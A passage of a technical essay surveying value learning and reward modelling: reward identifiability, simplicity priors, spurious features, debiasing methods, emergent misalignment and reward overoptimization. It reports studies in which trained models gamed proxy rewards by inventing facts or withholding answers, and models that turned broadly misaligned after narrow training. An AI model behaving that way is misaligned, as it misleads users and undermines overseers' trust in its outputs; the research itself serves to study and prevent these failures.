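Other behaviour can change this. Suppose she also pays for a programme that keeps cigarettes out of her reach. The view that she likes smoking now needs a further clause to explain why she pays somebody to prevent it. If that clause takes more than 20 bits, the account with the craving becomes shorter. Simplicity can therefore give the sensible answer when one bias explains many different actions, but only if the bias takes few bits to state in the learner's language and the strange rewards take many.

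Even with a fixed planner, behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains for the three standard planners. If people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often, their behaviour reveals everything needed to rank courses of action in the environment where the learner observed them. Perfectly rational behaviour reveals less, since someone who always picks the best option never shows how much better it is. None of the three planners guarantees that the learned reward function will still work when the environment changes.

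Skalse and Abate also prove that a prior on rewards can't remove this kind of ambiguity. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the learner sees the same data and gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. A prior can still help by making the learner favour the more likely reward function, so a simplicity prior is useful if simpler rewards are in fact more likely.

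### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that nobody could deduce from observation alone, such as "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want". They note that humans judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, people must share some normative assumptions.

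They link the result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are tells us how they ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning in general, saying that it turns facts about what people do into instructions for what a machine should do. The paper adds that if some values can't be compared on one scale, the "true" reward function doesn't exist, a problem that a better planner wouldn't solve.

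Asking people what they want does not remove the need for assumptions, because speech is also behaviour and π already includes it. To learn from the smoker's statement that she wants to quit, a machine needs assumptions about when people say what they mean. If 90 per cent of smokers who want to quit say so, and 30 per cent of the others say so too, her statement favours a real wish to quit by 3 to 1. Listening to smokers is not enough to find those percentages, because measuring them requires knowing who really wants to quit. Statements are still very useful, since "believe people about their own long-term goals, unless they have a reason to pretend" is a much shorter and more plausible assumption than a complete theory of human bias.

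Observing a person's reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. A learner that could read the steps leading to her call could tell these cases apart if it knew which of her thoughts stood for winning, but working that out again requires interpretation.

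Separating values from mistakes matters more when the machine can influence people. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, one compatible pair implies that she wanted it and another that the advertisement bypassed her judgement. A machine that always uses the first interpretation can count every successful manipulation as a satisfied preference. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a machine that treats people as irrational has a reason to take decisions away from them for their own good.

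### Learning biases along with rewards

If the right planner is unknown, a learner could try to infer it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They motivate it with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes she cares too much about short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that she can do it again.

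The researchers simulated people moving around small grids with rewarding and unpleasant squares. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network served as the planner. The researchers measured what fraction of the maximum reward someone could earn by acting on the inferred reward function.

| Method | Reward earned, average over all simulated people | Reward earned, optimal person only | Actions predicted, optimal person only |
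|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The method with the fewest assumptions predicted actions best, but its reward functions were nearly worthless. Anyone who chose a method by how well it predicted behaviour would have picked the worst one.

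The third and fourth methods did well because each relied on an extra assumption, either that some rewards were already known or that people are close to optimal. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. With an exact planner, the researchers recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward when the person was optimal but only 8.7 per cent when the person was noisy. They concluded that a learner needs a middle ground between learning biases freely and building in known ones.

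In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to infer reward directly from behaviour without a model of the planner. It came close to the best possible score on the grid tasks and also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations. The method requires people to behave the same way in training and in use, and someone to supply the correct rewards. That is easy for reaching and lifting objects, but for moral values the correct rewards are what the learner was supposed to find out, so whoever supplies them is now making the normative assumption.

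A learner that knows a person's bias can sometimes infer more about her preferences than it could if she were rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her move shows nothing about her preferences. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is over-optimistic can tell which reward is larger.

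More recent work adds further unknowns. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs and goals remains after observing its behaviour. The smoker might, for example, think that her brand is harmless. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people's behaviour stays fixed, and models a person who is still learning what she likes. A newcomer who eats at a bad café every day for a week may not have tried the others yet.

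### When the planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so much depends on how quickly small errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have both bad and good news. If actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can lead to a very large error in the reward. But the error has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur by accident. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

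expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition rules out people who prefer chocolate to vanilla and then switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Halving the error in the planner then halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Their experiments, including one with human players of a moon-landing game, agreed with this more hopeful result.

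Skalse and Abate are less hopeful. They prove that even a tiny mistake about how much people discount the future can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For example, a reward function might pay a bonus for entering a situation and take it back on leaving. With the right discount rate, the two cancel and behaviour doesn't change, so the learner can't detect them. But if the person values a reward at 99 per cent as much for each step of delay and the learner assumes 98 per cent, about 10 of a 1,000 bonus is left over after every visit, and a larger bonus leaves more. A preference for small rewards would help here in practice, because it rules out enormous bonuses that nobody has reason to believe in.

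Mistakes about which options people had can be worse. If a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a machine that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the machine takes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of what she wants.

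Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the planner is already nearly right and that the data single out one best reward, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. A learner that treats an addiction as a preference has made a large error, which better estimates of the discount rate won't correct.

### What this means for reward models

Reward models trained on comparisons avoid the problem by fixing a very simple planner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the gap between two scores by a number β. Each rater has a single β, which measures how closely their choices follow the scores and stays the same in every context. Changing the sign of both β and the scores leaves every probability the same. The result is the pair (−p, −R) again, and no number of comparisons could rule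 it out. Developers rule it out by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people more often choose the answer they value more. This assumption is normative, though hardly anyone would object to it.

The rest of the planner is more doubtful. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that the method assumes raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term aims. Any consistent mistake they make therefore goes into the reward. Suppose raters favour longer answers because length looks like thoroughness at a glance. The term for length could belong to the reward, meaning that people value length, or to the planner, meaning that they mistake length for thoroughness. Both versions predict the same choices and take about the same number of bits. A stronger simplicity prior might remove the term if it explains few choices, but it would be just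 as likely to remove a real value of the same size.

The conditions under which people rate answers could cause mistakes of this kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions can shift a whole group's preferences in one direction even when the raters work independently, and that the reward model can then learn this shift. The paper presents this as plausible and testable, not established. An experiment could show, for example, that tired raters prefer longer answers than rested raters do, but it couldn't show that the rested raters' preferences are closer to what people value.

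Most people would believe these assumptions anyway, so a developer could build on them. As in the method of learning from tasks with known rewards, the developer could collect a small set of judgements from people who had plenty of time, the relevant facts and a chance to reconsider. A learner could treat these judgements as close to what people value, work out how quick ratings differ from them, and correct the much larger set of quick ratings accordingly. The simplicity prior could then help the learner find a short description of that difference.

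## What regularization makes a reward model learn

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from raters who make no mistakes. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which is also the longer one in 95 pairs. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with good answers in the training data but doesn't make them good. The rule "choose the more accurate answer" fits all 100 pairs, while "choose the longer answer" gets five wrong, and recording which five takes about 29 bits. Under the two-part code, the learner adopts accuracy only if describing that concept takes fewer than 29 bits more than describing length.

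Comparing lengths takes a line of code, while judging accuracy takes knowledge of whatever the answers are about. The simplest feature to compute need not be the one people value, and a learner that starts with no such knowledge will prefer length. How many extra bits accuracy can cost depends on the prior and the data:

| Version of the example | Extra bits accuracy can cost |
|---|---|
| As described | 29 |
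| Simplicity prior twice as strong | 14 |
| Raters choose wrongly, at random, in a tenth of the pairs | 12 |
| 1,000 comparisons with the same proportions | 286 |
| 100 comparisons, with the shorter answer more accurate in 50 | 100 |

A stronger prior therefore makes this problem worse. More data of the same kind helps, but pairs in which a short answer beats a long one help much more per pair.

### What counts as simple in a network

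Developers train reward models with methods that favour some solutions over others, rather than measuring the models' concepts in bits. Each method amounts to a different measure of simplicity.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. In ordinary gradient descent, this is equivalent to the L2 penalty, and so to a Gaussian prior on the weights. The effect of weight decay depends on how strongly the network already represents each feature. Suppose the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, and two answers differ by 1 on the network's measure of length but only by 0.1 on its measure of accuracy. Producing a score gap of 3 takes a weight of 3 on length or 30 on accuracy. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is 100 times as large when the model relies on accuracy.

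Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every case, so the network keeps what it learned first. Experiments cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) found that networks fit simpler functions earlier. In the example, the network would probably learn about length first, and training might stop before the five exceptions had much effect.

An information bottleneck limits how much information about an answer reaches the part of the network that computes the score. Training looks for a compressed version z of the network's internal state h that maximises

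I(z; r) − λ I(h; z)

where I is shared information, r is the reward signal in people's choices, and λ sets the penalty for keeping information. This removes details that don't help predict choices, but length does help. Knowing which answer is longer supplies about 0.71 of the 1 bit in each choice, so a tight bottleneck could keep length and drop accuracy.

The built-in preference for simple patterns, which GPT-3 showed with number sequences, also affects which features a network uses. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that Harshay Shah and colleagues proved that certain networks are biased towards simple decision boundaries, and found that networks rely on simple features even when these predict less well. The strength of this preference depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks learned from images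 that combined an easy handwritten digit with a harder picture. Standard networks relied mostly on the digit. Changing the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, could make them rely more on either part, although with enough training they still came to rely mainly on simple features.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure

Large networks can predict new cases well, which they shouldn't do if simplicity meant having few parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave images random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, so they could memorise the data. Yet when the same networks learned from the correct labels, they did well on new images. They did only slightly worse without weight decay and two other common regularizers.

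Once a network is large enough to fit all its training data, making it larger can still reduce its errors on new cases. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that researchers attribute this pattern, called double descent, to a built-in preference for some of the solutions that fit the data over others. A model with few parameters can also be extremely flexible. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but any number of points can be placed so that some value of α will reproduce whatever yes-or-no labels they are given.

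Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied the built-in preference for simple functions using functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, and the networks learned from 64 of them. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other combinations. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity did much better when the target was simple. When the researchers weakened this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, the networks did significantly worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

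Their explanation is that the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner will usually pick a complicated function unless its prior falls about as fast. The networks with the stronger preference for simplicity had roughly such a prior. But the function they reached most often, which fitted all 64 training cases, was typically simpler than the target. A reward model could similarly match every recorded choice and still leave out part of what people value.

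Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling such a preference "simplicity" doesn't explain why it works. Statistical theory gives guarantees for learners restricted to a limited class of rules, but they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single rule with its accuracy on new cases. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use doesn't provide that connection, because it holds for any code chosen in advance, including one that gives bizarre rules short names. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that there is less to explain, since simple linear models can reproduce both double descent and harmless memorisation. On either view, a built-in preference helps a value learner only if the functions that networks easily learn resemble what people value.

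### When a network switches to a harder feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks choose features as the two-part code predicts. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also went with the right answer, but less reliably than its shape. The researchers estimated the complexity of each feature from the extra bits a network needed while it was still learning to use it. The predicted number of examples at which a network should switch to the harder feature is

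N = (extra bits to describe the harder feature) / (bits it saves per example)

In the earlier example, accuracy saves 0.286 bits per comparison relative to length. If accuracy takes 500 more bits to describe, the reward model should switch from length to accuracy after about 1,750 comparisons. Across many versions of the digit task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the networks switched gradually.

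In another version, each image also had a small watermark. Together with the other features, the watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but using them required memorising many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks when they had more. A reward model with enough data might likewise learn to recognise where a prompt came from and copy the habits of the people who rated prompts from that source.

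These networks started from random weights, but a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to adopt. This could be as true of a confident tone or agreement with the user as of accuracy.

### Debiasing by separating features

Reward models learn biases related to length, but the direction can vary. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between score and length in five reward models on AlpacaEval and found an average size of 0.32. In the mathematics tests in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. A fixed penalty on length would make that bias worse.

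Some researchers try to separate spurious features from the rest before training the reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) start with a spurious attribute that someone has named. They train one network to compress each text into numbers and another to reconstruct the text from those numbers. Training also separates the numbers that vary with the attribute from those that are independent of it, and the reward model receives only the independent ones. They prove that this can recover the right information if the attribute has a rich enough influence on the spurious part.

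In one test, they put "Yes, you are right." before 80 per cent of the correct answers to users who already held the right opinion, and before 20 per cent of the wrong answers to users who held the wrong one. In another, the positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. They then varied these proportions in the test data. The lowest accuracy of each method was:

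| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour or size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| With a penalty for varying with the spurious attribute | 54% | 34% |
| With separated features | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The ordinary model did worse than chance on the reviews because it had learned the shortcut and the test reversed it. Separating the features raised the score to 60 per cent, which is still low for telling positive reviews from negative ones. Much of the improvement came from compression alone, since a reward model that received all the numbers, including the spurious ones, reached 55 per cent. Separation had a larger effect on a direct measure of reliance on colour and size, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

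The method also assumes that the features people value are independent of the spurious one. In the 100 comparisons, accuracy correlates with length, so applying the method strictly would discard accuracy too. Ng and colleagues have a second theorem for cases where nobody has named the spurious feature. It shows that the features every rater responds to can be recovered if all raters respond to everything that matters and no spurious feature influences all of them. This approach would therefore keep a bias towards length that every rater shared and discard a value that some raters ignored.

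CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' method, works without anyone naming the bias. It splits the network's internal state into two parts and computes the score from the first, which also has an information bottleneck. A second network predicts people's choices from the other part, and training changes that part until the predictions fail. To test the method, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. They then evaluated the reward models on data where the phrase appeared in 30 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers. Compared with models trained on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM, an earlier method that uses only a bottleneck, and 1.7 for CausalRM.

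CausalRM's objective doesn't mark any feature as spurious, so it isn't clear why the method works so well. The added phrase helps predict choices in the training data, so the second network should move it from the unused part to the part that determines the score. Given InfoRM's result, the bottleneck probably explains some of the benefit.

In another test, on mathematics problems, InfoRM picked the better solution 66.1 per cent of the time, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9. But training a language model to score highly on InfoRM reduced the share of problems it solved from 66.9 to 48.0 per cent. Training with the ordinary reward model raised that share to 67.8 per cent, and training with CausalRM raised it to 74.0. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore didn't predict how well a language model trained with it would solve problems.

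### When the pressure moves to another bias

Suppose a developer removes length as a cue from the 100 comparisons, and the more accurate answer also sounds more confident in 90 of them. A rule based on confidence gets the other 10 wrong, and recording those errors takes about 47 bits. The learner adopts an accuracy rule if describing it takes fewer than 47 bits more than describing the confidence rule. Otherwise it replaces the length shortcut with a confidence shortcut, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

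Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to score highly on a reward model, with a penalty for each token of its answers. They compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty, running each version four times. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, training left both at their original levels. This is probably partly because hedges lengthen answers, so the penalty discourages them. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from cutting useful words, which they treat as a separate fault called overcorrection.

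They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect such problems. Their proof uses four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, which differ only in the language model that training starts from. Every test score is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Yet training leads to a clean success in the first case, a success that also strengthens another bias in the second, substitution in the third and overcorrection in the fourth. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to examine the language model's answers after training and measure other likely biases as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to do this.

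They retested one published correction on AlpacaEval. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all the questions. But among answers to the same question, the four most advanced reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. A language model has to choose among answers to the same question, so the pooled figure was misleading.

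### Penalties and better data

Accuracy is a more complex feature than length, so a stronger penalty on complexity can't make a learner prefer it, but better data can. If the shorter answer is the more accurate one in half of the 100 pairs, length doesn't predict the choices, and accuracy is worth adopting even if it takes up to 100 extra bits to describe. Penalties are more useful against the opposite fault, in which a model with plenty of data memorises watermarks or quirks of particular raters.

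Balancing the data works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Pairs chosen to separate accuracy from length may still leave accuracy tied to confidence. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* suggests looking for unknown shortcuts by first training a deliberately small network. If that network does well on a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades, it has probably found a superficial cue. This reverses the usual preference for simplicity, because a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution.

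A developer could then give more weight to the cases the small network gets wrong. In the example, these would be the five pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate, and they are the only evidence that length isn't what people want. But if raters sometimes make mistakes, the developer can't tell from the recorded choices whether these five are mistakes too. If they are, extra weight would make the model learn them. Asking people to judge those five pairs again, with more time, would take little effort and would help far more than adjusting the penalty.

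### Narrow training and general solutions

A network's preference for simple solutions can also make it generalize too widely. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* recounts the original finding, in which models trained to write insecure code asserted that AI is superior and argued that women are biologically inferior. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations had similar effects. The change to the model can be very small. In the same paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced the misalignment with the simplest kind of adapters (small added sets of weights) on just nine layers of a model with 14 billion parameters.

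The two-part code suggests an explanation. "Give bad advice" and "give bad advice about money, and good advice otherwise" fit a dataset of bad financial advice equally well, but a simplicity prior favours the general rule because it is shorter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues later found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. None of the 29 schedules counted in their conference abstract produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still exist.

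The general solution is more complicated than "be evil". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation, the less harmful the retrained model's answer was, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The paper also found no single internal direction for misalignment. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. The penalty for the extra clause in the narrow rule may therefore depend on how similarly the network represents the two subjects.

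Some of the reported behaviour has more ordinary causes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in response length. Forgetting earlier safety training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and found some broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though more with the lowest-voted ones. Forgetting might explain the effect of the good answers, which a preference for a general rule of giving bad advice can't.

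Even so, the results suggest that networks compress values without anyone adding a simplicity prior. What they learn about money carries over to medicine because they already represent something the two have in common. The same tendency could benefit people. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the hope that human feedback is close enough to human values that the simplest fit will be the intended behaviour, despite errors in the feedback. It cites a 2023 experiment in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Letting the strong model first study the subject without labels reliably helped it recover the right answers.

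The obvious way to keep a lesson narrow is to include examples where it doesn't apply. If good medical advice were mixed in with the bad financial advice, the narrow rule's extra clause would help explain the examples. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially when the prompts are longer.

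## What happens when an oversimplified objective is optimized

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a bad guide to action. Suppose people value two things, a and b, and the true value of an outcome is √a + √b. In the cases a learner has seen, a ranged from 5 to 20, but b ranged only from 48 to 52. The rule "more a is better" picks the better outcome in about 96 per cent of random pairs from these cases. With 100 comparisons, adding b to the rule would save about 25 bits in encoding people's choices. If adding b takes 30 bits, a learner that minimizes the total length of a two-part code will leave it out.

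That does little harm if the learner only makes predictions, because its error rate will stay about the same on similar cases. But a system that acts on the rule moves beyond similar cases because it looks for outcomes with as much *a* as possible, and some ways to get more *a* use up *b*.

### When leaving something out does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of omission is harmful. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimizes a proxy objective, a stand-in for what people want that includes only some of these attributes.

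Suppose a and b share a budget of 100 units, and the world starts with 10 units of a, 50 of b and 40 unused. A machine that maximizes only a first uses the unused units, then starts converting b into a. The table shows the true value at each stage for square roots and for logarithms.

| Stage | a | b | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 50 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Spare units used up | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
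| Most of b converted | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Almost all of b converted | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

In both cases the machine helps at first and then does harm. With square roots the damage is limited, and the world ends up only slightly worse than it started. With logarithms, each halving of b causes a loss of about 0.69, however little is left, so the total loss has no limit.

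Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could trade any remaining amount for more of an attribute the proxy includes. Whether this is disastrous depends on whether, for every level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes value below any given level, whichever algorithm is used.

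Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy the condition. If the true value were simply a + b, the machine would raise it from 60 to 100, and converting b into a would then leave it at 100. So the harm depends on the shape of people's values as well as on what the objective leaves out. Diminishing returns seem common, since few people would give up all their friends for twice as much free time.

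The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They optimize the first two and leave out the others, including well-being, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes they optimize.

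One remedy is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the square-root example it would then stop at 14.1, the best possible outcome. But it would have to identify which attributes to leave alone. The other remedy is for people to update the objective regularly. At the start, an extra unit of a is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of b, so the machine should pursue a. At 50 units each they are worth the same, so the machine should stop or people should change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates lead to steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A very simple objective can therefore be safe for a short time.

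### Errors in a complicated reward

A weaker simplicity prior might have kept b, but it could also have led to overfitting. A reward model that fits accidental patterns in its data gives some outputs the wrong scores, and an optimizer favors high-scoring outputs whether or not the scores are right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

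If the errors are independent of true value and both follow a bell curve, the damage is mild. The expected gain in true value is

proxy gain × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, true value keeps rising with the score, but half as fast on average. An answer that scores 4 points above average is therefore, on average, 2 points better.

Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives an enormous bonus to one answer in 10,000. A test on 1,000 answers has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one that gets the bonus, but a system that generates 60,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly choose an answer that does. A stronger simplicity prior might remove this error, but it might also remove b, and accuracy on ordinary cases would hardly change either way.

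### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure these effects carefully. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

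R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slower decline.

Larger proxies and more data both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to how much it overoptimized, although the researchers tried only two sizes. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence.

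Those models are old, but the pattern has persisted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Writing out the criteria doesn't prevent it either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to satisfy written rubrics for medical answers. Its gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72 per cent.

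How far it is safe to optimize depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true value is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence, σ the spread of true values, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, raises the limit the data sets on improvement by about 37 per cent, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. K should grow only with the logarithm of M. In experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the best gold score followed the predicted curve closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm, which also implies slow growth, fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

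Two reward models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against two proxies that were each right on 79.8 per cent of held-out comparisons. Neither proxy measured factual accuracy, so truth was the omitted b. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and models trained on it left 67 to 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

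Another experiment added random audits, which replaced the proxy's score with the gold score and fined answers that the proxy had overrated. When the expected fine was the same, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument for regular correction.

A more accurate judge can even train a worse model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models to judge short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight comparisons, language models trained by the direct judges reached higher gold ratings. One reasoning judge also became a worse trainer after further training raised its accuracy from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent. The gold judge itself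 answered directly, which may have favoured judges like it. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the model trained by a direct judge 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

In the same experiments, larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. Weaker KL penalties also tended to help, whereas Wang and colleagues saw slightly more damage when they loosened theirs. These results are probably compatible, because a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point limits its improvement before the peak and its decline afterwards.

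But a KL penalty limits how hard a system optimizes, whatever its reward model has learned, so it isn't a simplicity prior on values. The results on reward models themselves mostly favour larger ones, which is another reason not to equate a simplicity prior with a small number of parameters.

### Divergence in extreme cases

Optimization also leads to cases where the data don't distinguish one rule from another. Suppose the learner does take b into account but is unsure how. One rule assigns b a value of √b, and another assigns it 7.07 + 3.54 ln(b/50).

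| b | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.75 | 7.72 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 6.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −6.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −23.04 |

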